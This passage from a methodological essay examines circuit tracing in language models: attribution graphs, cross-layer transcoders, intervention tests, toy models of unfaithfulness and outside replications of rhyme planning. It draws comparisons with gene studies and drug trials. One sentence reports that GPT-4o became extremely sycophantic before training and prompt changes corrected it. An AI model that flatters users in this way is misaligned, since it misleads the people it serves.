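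Their objection identifies a weakness in the case studies, where researchers can excuse a failed intervention by saying that their account is incomplete. Preregistration alone wouldn't have helped much with the Michael Jordan question, where the "unknown name" features failed to produce a refusal. The claim that "these features contribute, along with others we haven't found" fits either outcome, even if it is registered in advance. To make the theory harder to vary, Lindsey and colleagues would have to say roughly how much the features contribute, or under what conditions they should be enough to cause a refusal.

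*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* (Ledgerwood, 2018) separates registering a prediction, which makes it possible to falsify a theory, from registering an analysis plan, which controls the rate of false positives. In circuit tracing, writing down a prediction such as "suppressing Dallas will produce another state's capital" takes a minute and is unlikely to stifle curiosity. Fixing the pruning threshold, layer range and multiplier before knowing how the model responds could waste a whole study. The worry about premature rigour mostly concerns fixing the analysis, so it's a poor reason for not recording predictions.

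### Interpretability's own record

Some critics think interpretability already has a track record, and a bad one. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, write that new findings have routinely generated excitement but "none have stood the test of time". They offer five examples, which don't include attribution graphs:

- **Feature visualisations.** Researchers generated images to show what a neuron in an image classifier responds to. Neurons often turned out to respond to several unrelated things.
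- **Saliency maps.** A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when its authors set layers of the network to random values, so they can't have revealed much about what the network had learned.
- **A neuron in BERT.** The neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in this language model, but to different kinds when researchers tried another dataset.
- **A circuit in Chinchilla.** Google DeepMind spent months finding components involved in one task in this 70-billion-parameter model. They performed less well when the team slightly changed the task's format.
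- **Sparse autoencoders.** These break a model's activations into sparse features, much as a CLT does. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

These failures have different implications. The saliency maps were largely an artefact. The Chinchilla circuit was real but incomplete, and the sparse autoencoder result concerns whether the features are useful and leaves open whether they exist. The BERT neuron should worry circuit tracers most, because they also label features by looking at the texts that activate them. A new dataset exposed the mistake, and confirmatory testing is meant to catch mistakes of this kind.

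Five chosen examples can't establish "none", either. *Zoom In* reported a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and called such neurons a major challenge. Its curve detectors seem to be a finding that lasted at least a little. The team found them in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, although it described its evidence across models as anecdotal.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue more generally that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation that a person can grasp without losing the edge cases, where the risks often are. They prefer to study patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks has worked on. The compression argument is strong against any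 promise to explain a whole model in a page, but weaker against an attribution graph, which explains only one output. Anyone who wanted to rely on such graphs for safety would still have to deal with the edge cases eventually.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics in general, without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. He describes neural networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He argues that they should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. He also lists cases where interpretability led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue repeated patterns, led to improvements in state space models, a rival design.

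Potts adds that people once dismissed number theory and neural networks as irrelevant. This is weak evidence, because it leaves out the fields that were neglected for good reason. Neither his successes nor the failures Hendrycks and Hiscott cite show how reliable interpretability research is. To judge that, we would need to know how many of its findings somebody has rechecked and how many of those held up, and neither essay reports this.

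Potts concedes that he still has no success story to point to on safety. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knew, neither step involved circuit analysis. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when that testing began to fail.

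### Genes for depression

Olah and Jermyn, Hendrycks and Hiscott, and Potts all use analogies with other sciences, but none of them discusses the search for depression genes or the rules for approving drugs. Both are useful here, the gene search because it is a well-documented failure within biology.

Starting in the 1990s, researchers looked for genetic causes of depression among genes with a plausible biological role, such as the one for the serotonin transporter. They reported promising associations, but other teams then got inconsistent results. One proposed explanation was that the genes mattered only in certain environments. A 2003 paper reported that a serotonin transporter variant made stressful events more likely to lead to depression, and it had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018.

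*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) cites a review of 103 studies of candidate gene-by-environment interactions in psychiatry. The median sample was 345 people, and 96% of novel findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

Border and colleagues identified 18 genes that had been studied for depression at least ten times. They preregistered their analyses and used data on 621,214 people, in subsamples of 62,138 to 443,264. For 16 of the genes, they could test a specific, commonly studied variant. They ran eight tests per variant for a direct effect and 32 for an interaction with childhood trauma or other adversity, with a significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. One of the 128 direct tests was significant, and none of the 512 interaction tests were. If all 640 tests had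 been independent, chance alone would have produced about two significant results. The one significant result was an effect of less than 2% on scores for current depression severity.

Poor data is unlikely to explain the null results. In the same data, childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66. Simulations also showed that, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records had been assigned at random, the study would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to detect. The only notable exception to the null results was the gene DRD2, which passed a test of the whole gene in one of the two main samples but not the other.

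Pooling the small studies hadn't solved the problem. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) listed 26 genes for which researchers had combined earlier results, and seven were significant. Border and colleagues tested variants of five of those seven, and none of the five passed. This is a discouraging precedent for the hope that more case studies, selected in the same way, will add up to a general claim. Interest in single genes also continued after 2019. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026), a systematic review, still assessed single-gene findings and warned that such studies tended to combine large effects with modest samples and flexible analysis.

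The candidate-gene case doesn't simply favour confirmatory standards, because those researchers started with hypotheses. Genome-wide association studies did better by scanning millions of variants with no view about which ones mattered. This gives Olah and Jermyn a very clear example of researchers misled by the hypotheses they happened to have. However, the scans also had huge samples and a very strict threshold for significance. The strongest variant in one large scan raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%, and detecting it reliably would take about 34,100 people, roughly a hundred times the median sample in the review. When Border and colleagues checked the 16 leading results from that scan in a separate sample, three passed, in line with the two to seven they expected.

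| | Candidate-gene studies | Genome-wide scans | Circuit-tracing case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the search starts | A few genes that make biological sense | Millions of variants, with no favourites | Every feature active on a prompt, usually with no favourites |
| Amount of data | Median of 345 people in one review | 480,359 people in one large study | Often one main prompt, sometimes 25 to 100 |
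| Test for a finding | Statistical significance, with many possible analyses | The same test for every variant, with a threshold of 5 in 100 million | Researchers judge whether the effects make sense |
| Can researchers change the cause and observe the result? | No | No | Yes |

Circuit tracing starts its search like a genome-wide scan but has the small samples and flexible analysis of a candidate-gene study. The last row shows an important advantage it has over both. Another difference is that depression has very many tiny causes, while a model's answer to one question may have a few large ones, and you don't need 34,100 prompts to see a large effect. The answer to the Dallas question probably does have a few large causes, but a tendency to deceive may not, and nobody can tell whether it does from a readable graph of one deceptive answer.

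### Drug trials

Drug regulation uses both exploratory and confirmatory research, but for different purposes. Under ICH E9, a guideline on trial statistics that European, Japanese and American regulators adopted in 1998, researchers can use exploratory trials to look for a suitable dose or group of patients, adjusting their plans as they learn. The results count as evidence, but formal proof that a drug works has to come from confirmatory trials, with hypotheses stated in advance. A single trial can include both kinds of analysis if its protocol distinguishes between them.

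The idea that carries over best from other sciences is that the standard should depend on how a result is used. Chemists don't have to preregister a hunch about a molecule. Similarly, an AI company could treat an attribution graph as a hunch until it wants to cite the graph as a reason to release a model.

The details of drug trials carry over less well to circuit tracing. Confirmatory trials mostly test whether patients get better, and a regulator can approve a drug whose mechanism nobody understands. The equivalent for AI might be a test of whether an alarm based on a circuit goes off when the model misbehaves. The alarm could pass even if the researchers were wrong about how the circuit worked. A drug also remains the same molecule for decades, while AI companies replace their models so often that a model could be out of use before a two-year trial ended.

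### What changes when researchers can rerun the system

Potts is right that a neural network is unusually accessible, but this doesn't always favour exploration. Human studies are often small because people are expensive to recruit. Once someone has trained a CLT, running another hundred prompts takes little work, and Patel and colleagues showed that a language model can do much of the labelling. So the complaint that rigour makes each guess too much work to test is weaker here than in psychology, at least for behaviours with a known right answer.

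Easy reruns also make it easier to fool yourself. A geneticist who disliked a result had to find more people, but a circuit researcher can try twenty layer ranges in an afternoon and keep the best. Brain imaging has a similar problem, and one team found apparent activity in a dead salmon when it didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Rerunning the same prompt with the same settings barely counts as replication, because a deterministic system should give the same numbers. New evidence has to come from new prompts, a newly trained replacement model, or another analyst making their own choices.

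The best reason to judge circuit tracing more generously than candidate-gene research is that researchers can intervene on the model. They can come close to switching off a feature in Haiku and rerunning the same prompt, whereas nobody can switch off a gene in a depressed patient and replay the patient's life. A well-chosen intervention on a single prompt can therefore establish more than a single patient's history could. Comparisons with other sciences cannot settle whether the published interventions were well chosen.

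Even with full access to a model, researchers still need to explore. They can read every activation and not know which combinations matter, just as a complete list of someone's genetic variants doesn't explain their depression. The features also come from the CLT, and a different CLT might divide the same activations differently. Only Anthropic has this access to Haiku. Another microscopist could check what Hooke saw by examining a slice of cork, but outside researchers have to look for the same mechanisms in other models.

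## Intervention experiments and tests against known answers

Intervening on the original model is the strongest check circuit tracing has, but some interventions test much less than they seem to. In parts of the standard experiment, the setup guarantees that the graph and the model agree, even if the graph describes the wrong mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of a model's computation their graphs cover and how well the graphs predict interventions. They used 18L, a small 18-layer research model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, roughly half the error for Haiku, so the graphs in the Haiku case studies would probably score worse.

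### How much of the computation a graph covers

A direct way to test the replacement model is to run it without error corrections. With the largest CLT, its top choice for the next token matched 18L's on half of a random sample of prompts. The sample contained only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would presumably be closer on ordinary text, which includes easier cases.

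Attribution graphs include the corrections as error nodes, so it's more useful to ask how much of the influence in a graph comes from those nodes. The team used two scores for this. The completeness score looks at each node separately. It takes the share of the node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, as opposed to error nodes, and averages this over the graph, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is stricter, because it follows influence all the way back from the output and counts only what began at the prompt's tokens. If $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, $m_t$ is the node's influence on the output, and $I$ is the total influence on the output that begins at tokens or at errors, then

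$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t m_t\,(1-e_t)}{\sum_t m_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \frac{I_{\text{tokens}}}{I_{\text{tokens}} + I_{\text{errors}}}$$

With the 10-million-feature CLT, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. Ameisen and colleagues print these scores beside one graph that they consider representative, for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", so the scores are probably not averages. For comparison, the team trained per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. These scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement.

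The two methods do about equally well at each step, so the CLT probably does much better from end to end because its paths are shorter. In another example, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If features or tokens supply 80% of the input at every CLT step, then $0.8^{2.3}$, or about 60%, of the influence traces back to the prompt. For per-layer transcoders, at 78% per step, the result is $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 40%. These estimates are rough, but both are close to the reported scores.

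A graph with fewer steps is an improvement only if the original model also takes few steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed into features at layer 1. This made the graph easier to read, but the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the CLT graph did not show. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT is unfaithful here if the original model does this.

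Both scores describe the replacement model, which could score a perfect 1 and still reach its answers differently from the original. The team deliberately did not score the simplified diagrams in the case studies, because they omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

### What an intervention holds fixed

Most of the published interventions use a procedure called constrained patching:

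1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its feature activations, attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a feature $s$ (or a group), a multiplier $M$ and a range of layers. The last layer in the range is the intervention layer.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, work out what the MLP output would be if the feature had $M$ times its usual activation and nothing else had changed: $\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s W_{dec,s}^{\ell}$.
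4. Put these values into the model, so that MLPs in the range can't react to the change. Keep attention frozen and let the later MLPs compute as usual.
5. Compare the features and the output with those from the original run.

Constrained patching fixes all the MLP outputs in the range at the outset to avoid counting part of a feature's effect twice. Adding the effect at every layer and letting everything react would be simpler, but it can cause double counting. For example, if a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, what happens at layer 3 may be partly a result of what happened at layer 2. Adding the effect by hand at both layers would then count some of it twice.

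The price is that agreement within the range is automatic. Take a target feature $t$ that reads from the model no later than the intervention layer. Nothing before it has changed except the direct contribution of $s$, which travels through frozen attention. If normalisation stays fixed too, the input to $t$ changes by

$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

where $A_{s \to t}$ is the edge in the graph. Suppose $t$ has a total input of 10, of which 3 comes from $s$. With a multiplier of −1, the input to $t$ falls by 6, to 4. The experimenter has simply repeated the multiplication that produced the edge. A CLT whose features had nothing to do with the model's real mechanisms would pass this test as well.

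Beyond the intervention layer, the MLPs react to the intervention, so the result can contradict the graph. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on where the researchers observe the effect. The table below uses the earlier graph, in which feature A excites B and B excites C, and shows the case where the researchers suppress A.

| What they observe | Can it contradict the graph? |
|---|---|
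| B falls, at or before the intervention layer | No, the procedure forces this result |
| B falls, after the intervention layer | Yes, if mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh the edge from A |
| C falls, after the intervention layer | Yes, also because the original model may have no step from B to C |
| The model's next word changes | Yes, and nobody needs the CLT to read the result |

Lindsey and colleagues trust effects on the model's output most, for the reason in the last row. The activation of the "Texas" features is measured with the CLT, and part of any change in it may be automatic. The probability of "Austin" is a property of the original model, and anyone can understand it.

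Output tests also have limits, which are clearest in arithmetic. Haiku correctly answered 36+59 with 95, and the graph had separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. The tens digit survived both times, which supports the separate paths, but neither result explains how the new last digit came about. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would give the 8 in 98, but doing the same with the 6 would give 92, not 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against "such numerology".

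The range of layers also involves a trade-off. A short range captures only part of a CLT feature's effect, but a long one leaves few layers that can respond to the intervention. If the range covers the whole model, the experiment doesn't test knock-on effects.

The team used the graph to predict this trade-off for the prompt that 18L, Haiku's smaller relative, completed with the acronym DAG. The "Analytics" features acted mainly through later features at layer 13 and beyond, so the effect of suppressing them should level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extends over the layers that need to change in response. The team then varied the end of the range and compared the results with this prediction. The prediction is more demanding than "the probability will fall" because it describes the shape of a whole curve.

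### How well the graphs predict interventions

The most systematic test in *Circuit Tracing* uses neither supernodes nor hand-picked features. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, always using the same range, from the feature's own layer to two layers later. They recorded the effects on downstream features and compared the size of each effect with the influence the graph assigned to that pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.72.

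That is a good result, but it deserves a slight discount. Some pairs are directly connected within the range, so their agreement is almost automatic, and the 0.72 pools them with pairs that provide a real test. The comparison also used absolute sizes, so it would not have revealed cases where the graph shows one feature exciting another that it actually inhibits. A rank correlation of 0.72 also accounts for only about half the variation in the ranks.

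In a companion test, the team switched off features on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence along all paths predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. So the longer paths in the graph contain some information about the model.

In a third kind of test, the team gave the replacement model and 18L the same nudge at one token position and compared the resulting changes layer by layer. The replacement model included its error corrections, so the two models agreed exactly before the nudge. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The cosine similarity was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of nudge.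 Two changes of the same size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so after one layer the replacement model seems to get the size of the change about right and the direction somewhat wrong.

The discrepancies then compound. The predicted direction of the response gets gradually less accurate, while the predicted size can be badly wrong, perhaps because the replacement model keeps normalisation frozen. Larger CLTs don't solve this. They reconstructed 18L's activations better, but their responses to perturbations were, if anything, slightly less faithful.

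This is a problem for the most interesting claims, which tend to involve several steps across many layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that it also seems at odds with their case studies, where the interventions mostly worked. That may be partly because strongly perturbing a whole group of features can have the expected effect even when the fine detail of the graph is wrong. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level", with substantial room for improvement at finer levels.

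### Picking the best layer

The case-study interventions are less strict than the tests on 20 prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues say so in their limitations section. They typically perturbed whole supernodes, checked only whether effects went in the right direction, and reported the layer where the effect was largest.

Each of these choices makes it easier for an experiment to succeed. If six features are suppressed together, the experiment can succeed even if one of them does nothing. A prediction about the direction of an effect can be right by chance about half the time. The odds are better still when the prediction is that the correct answer will become less likely, because almost any serious damage to a model has that effect.

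Choosing the best layer gives each hypothesis several chances to succeed. If each of 20 layers carried a 5% risk of a false alarm and the layers were independent, the overall risk would be 64%. But layers overlap heavily. Interventions that end at layers 9 and 10 change the same features on the same prompt and share nearly all of the patch, so if one does nothing, the other probably does nothing either. If the 20 layers behaved like three independent attempts, the overall risk would be 14%. The true rate for these experiments is probably somewhere between 5% and 64%, a range too wide to be reassuring.

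Picking the best layer can make a marginal effect look real, but a large and specific effect on the output is still informative. Suppose irrelevant features, pushed equally hard at a given layer, would make Haiku complete the Dallas sentence with the right capital, "Constantinople", once in 10,000 attempts. Then the chance of seeing it at one or more of 20 layers is at most 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%, however the results at different layers are related.

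The strength of the argument depends on how surprising the word is. "Sacramento" is weaker evidence than "Constantinople", because Haiku already assigned "Sacramento" a 33% probability when the team only suppressed "Dallas". The 1 in 10,000 figure is also invented, and measuring the real rate requires a control with matched random features.

Researchers also have a decent reason to try several layers, since any one range captures only part of a feature's effect and a poor choice could hide a real mechanism. But they can choose well without looking at the results. They could use a fixed range, as in the test with the 0.72 correlation, or read the best range off the graph, as with the acronym, and commit to it before running the intervention.

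### When a transcoder takes a different route

It's hard to catch a transcoder using the wrong mechanism in a real language model, because nobody knows the right one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, therefore studied a model so simple that there was no doubt about how it worked. It takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

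$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. On ordinary random inputs, a transcoder trained to imitate this model found almost exactly the same solution. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The model has no special treatment for this input, but the transcoder developed a feature that recognised it and produced the whole answer at once.

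This happens because training penalises active features to encourage sparsity, and the faithful solution needs three of them for the repeated input, while a memorised answer needs only one. Olah found that the problem depended on the product of how often the input recurred and how strong the penalty was.

The transcoder's answer for the repeated input is correct, so checking its outputs on familiar data wouldn't reveal the problem, but changing an input slightly would. If you raise the first number from 1 to 1.1, the original model raises only the first output. The memorising feature responds to the three numbers together, so it raises all three outputs. The full table of such responses is called the Jacobian, and Olah tried penalising any difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. This removed the memorising feature, although some of the remaining features were still slightly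 off.

Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The experiment uses one layer and an artificial dataset, but it shows that a transcoder can be accurate, sparse and wrong about the mechanism. The conditions aren't unusual, since ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. Language models memorise some of these passages, so a feature for a licence could reflect memorisation by the model or only by the transcoder.

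Olah points out that having to match the model after every layer limits how far a transcoder can stray from it. CLTs loosen this constraint, because a feature at an early layer can supply the answer for a later one. Their training also encourages this, since the sparsity penalty for a feature depends on the combined length of everything it writes, to all layers. Writing equally strongly to two layers instead of one increases that length by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, while using a second feature for the later layer would roughly double the penalty.

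*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the consequence in another toy model, with weights set by hand so that the first layer compares two pairs of inputs and the second layer combines the results. A CLT trained on this model reproduced its outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features, replacing a two-step computation with a one-step lookup table. A lookup table is an unusually easy solution when there are only 16 possible inputs, and the evidence that the same thing happens in real language models is less direct.

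If this bias does affect large models, a CLT would tend to add false shortcuts to the Dallas graph and leave out intermediate steps. The path through Texas would then be more credible, because it appeared despite that tendency. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could be one of the false shortcuts, and it's also the part of the graph that the interventions tested least.

### A circuit that researchers already knew

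In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien partly worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons promote two-digit years greater than the starting year and suppress smaller ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire later checked whether circuit tracing would find the same mechanism.

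The team trained a CLT with 589,824 features and drew a graph for the 1711 sentence. For each of the ten most likely answers, they took the 16 features with the strongest direct effects, for a total of 160 before removing duplicates. They then ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years and calculated how strongly each feature promoted each possible ending. They picked nine of these features that were especially clear or interesting.

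Several of the nine features tended to fire just before the larger number in a sequence and promoted larger years, as a feature that compares years would. But the top-ranked feature for one of the most likely answers promoted years above about 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after 1790. On the 1711 sentence, a feature that favours every number above 12 looks the same as one that compares two years, and the difference showed only with other starting years. A graph of a single prompt can therefore mislead about what a feature does, even when the feature is real and relevant.

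Other features were narrower than the known neurons. One contributed only for starting years between 6 and 14, and another only for 11. The 14th most influential of 137 features for one answer promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task required. Another feature unexpectedly promoted even numbers after odd ones and fired on the "and" in "pros and cons".

Goodfire concluded that the results validate CLTs' ability to discover interesting structure, while acknowledging that the picture was less clean than the original. That is fair, but discovering relevant features is easier than recovering a circuit. The narrow features might combine to make a proper comparison across all years, with different ones covering different ranges. Goodfire measured each feature's contribution in isolation and reported no interventions, so we can't tell whether they do. It could have suppressed the selected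 features and checked whether GPT-2 started to choose years that were too early. It also had no rule for how close a match would count as a success.

### Comparing features with neurons

The known answer to the greater-than task was a description of neurons, which transcoders are supposed to improve on, so when the two disagree, it isn't obvious which is right. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined this in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The Anthropic Fellows Program supported the work, and Piotrowski works at Anthropic.

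They compared what each feature reads and writes with what each neuron reads and writes. If both matched the same neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, they called the feature a neuron feature. Such a match is very unlikely to be chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1. Neuron features were a minority in most of the transcoders, but they fired far more often than other features. In the later layers of the Gemma models, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity.

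They then compared Jacobians, the measure Olah had suggested. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP it imitated. The neuron features alone had about the same alignment, and all the other features together had only 0.05. They also retrained a transcoder with a million features from a different random start. Only about 22,000 features had a close match in the second run, and about half of those were neuron features.

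This is partly good news for circuit tracing. The neuron features correspond to real components of the model, and some of them clearly matter. When the researchers removed the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. But researchers train transcoders to find concepts that no single neuron represents, and the features for those concepts have the least support.

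The Jacobian test may be somewhat unfair to them. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a feature that copies a neuron will align well. Olah also expects some mismatch even from a good transcoder, because neurons that jointly represent one concept also represent parts of others. But he expects a real concept to leave a strong trace in the Jacobian even when it is spread over ten neurons, so 0.05 for all the remaining features combined is still low.

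Transcoders did better than neurons at very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases and checked the text that activated each candidate most strongly. The transcoder's feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. But a replacement model built from only the most active neurons, plus a small learned correction, made predictions closer to the original model's than the transcoder version did, even though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. So part of what a transcoder learns improves the reconstruction score without making the model's behaviour easier to reproduce.

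Nearly all of these results concern per-layer transcoders, and the Jacobian comparison covers only responses to tiny changes, not the large interventions in the case studies. The researchers took a preliminary look at two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They read this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a CLT working as intended should also show this pattern, since a feature that combines the work of several layers shouldn't look like a neuron in any one of them.

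## Independent follow-ups of the published findings

If attribution graphs are mainly a source of hypotheses, one way to judge them is to count how many of those hypotheses hold up when other people test them. Other studies bear on three of the Haiku findings: that the model plans rhymes, that it adds numbers along two parallel paths, and that it answers the Dallas question by way of Texas. Three findings are too few to estimate what share would hold up, and they aren't a random sample of the ten case studies. They are among the easiest to follow up, because small open models can also rhyme, add and recall capitals, and researchers can easily check the models' answers.

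### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights or its CLT. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) says the rhyme findings "cannot be independently reproduced" because the model is proprietary and the method is complex.

Outsiders can prompt Haiku and read its answers for as long as Anthropic offers the model. But they can't generate graphs for their own prompts, so they can't check how many prompts give readable graphs or how many poems activate planning features. They also can't relabel the features, repeat the swaps with matched random features, or train a second CLT to see whether the same features appear again.

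Outsiders have to test other models instead, so a negative result doesn't count as a failed replication, which would require repeating the study on the same system. If another model improvises its rhymes, Haiku may still plan its own. A positive result in another model shows that the mechanism isn't unique to Haiku, but it can't confirm the details of the Haiku graph. Disagreements are more informative when two teams study the same open model, as has happened with both rhyme and addition.

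Cost is another obstacle. According to Maar and colleagues, training a CLT for even a modest model takes days on an expensive GPU. They and several other teams therefore used simpler methods. Their results aren't affected by a transcoder's errors, but these methods test only the hypothesis, not the graph that suggested it.

Two of the four rhyme studies below are also less independent than they look, since each shares an author with the original papers (Emmanuel Ameisen in one case, Callum McDougall in the other). The overlap is not very worrying in Ameisen's case, because his follow-up found much less planning than the original did.

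### Rhyme planning

To plan a rhyme, a model must represent the ending early, in a way that affects which word it eventually writes, and it must choose the words in between to suit that ending. Researchers call these forward and backward planning. Forward planning alone is not very impressive, because any model that rhymes has to get the sound from the first line somehow, even if it only looks it up at the last word.

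In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that promoted "habit" and passed a causal test: suppressing them at an earlier token had to change the next word, change at least one word after that, and remove "habit" from the line. Haiku's "rabbit" features would presumably pass this test at the word "like". No features in Gemma passed, and those promoting "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it.

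The team's method can detect planning, since it found planning in 13 of 60 programming tasks that the model had solved. It found improvisation in 11 and was inconclusive on the other 36. However, the poem result comes from a single couplet. The criterion also requires a feature for a particular word, so it would miss a model that had planned to rhyme with "grab it" without choosing a specific word.

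In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran a much larger test on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had the models complete 985 couplets and drew graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. The graphs suggested that in the larger models, the rhyme has little influence on most of the second line. As the line nears its end, features that track this appear to make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound needed for the rhyme.

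To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and switched on those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%, which showed forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second lines and from those written under the intervention, then had the models complete both sets with the intervention still on. If the models had written the altered lines to lead up to the new rhyme, they should have produced it more often when completing those lines. They produced it about equally often with both sets, so the test did not show backward planning.

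Maar and colleagues got a more positive answer. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". For each pair of families, they computed the average difference in the model's activations at the end of the first line and added 1.5 times that difference to the activations at a single token. With this steering, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing".

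They tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second line, then having the model fill in the missing word. If the model had planned the second line around a rhyme, it should still complete the line with that rhyme, even without the first line to prompt it. All 23 models beat chance on this test, and the team called implicit planning "a universal mechanism".

Both teams tested Qwen-3 models, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. Beating chance is a weak test, since a shared topic could be enough to pass it. A first line about a bird's wing makes singing a likely subject for the second, whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Maar and colleagues partly answer this objection. With the first line unchanged, steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. But the steering itself may also shift the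 topic, since an average over lines ending in words like "night" and "light" could push the model towards writing about the dark.

Hanna and Ameisen's test has the opposite weakness. Their rules for finding rhyme features missed a fair number, so the intervention may have been too weak to reshape a whole line. Most likely, many models lean slightly towards a suitable ending as they write, but few plan for one as deliberately as Haiku did with "rabbit".

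The evidence for planning over very short distances is firmer. When Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun, and switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five often fixed the mistake, while multiplying random features did not. Maar and colleagues also found that, in all 23 models, steering towards a different noun shifted the choice of article.

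#### Where the rhyme is stored

Haiku's planning features were on the newline token between the two lines. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same arrangement in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the newline. The larger models in each family had a clear signal there.

The team then tested whether the models used the rhyme information that a probe could read at the newline. They ran two prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the newline activations from one run into the other. When they replaced these activations at every layer at once, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of samples. None of the other 13 models did so in more than 7%. The other models that could be redirected at all responded when the team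 instead replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. Some models therefore made almost no use of the rhyme at the newline even though a probe could read it there, which is a good reason not to infer a plan just because the information is present.

The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and at the most effective layer the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But Maar and colleagues also found a strong newline effect in Gemma-3-27B, using different prompts and a different intervention. They found one in only one other model, Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't show the effect.

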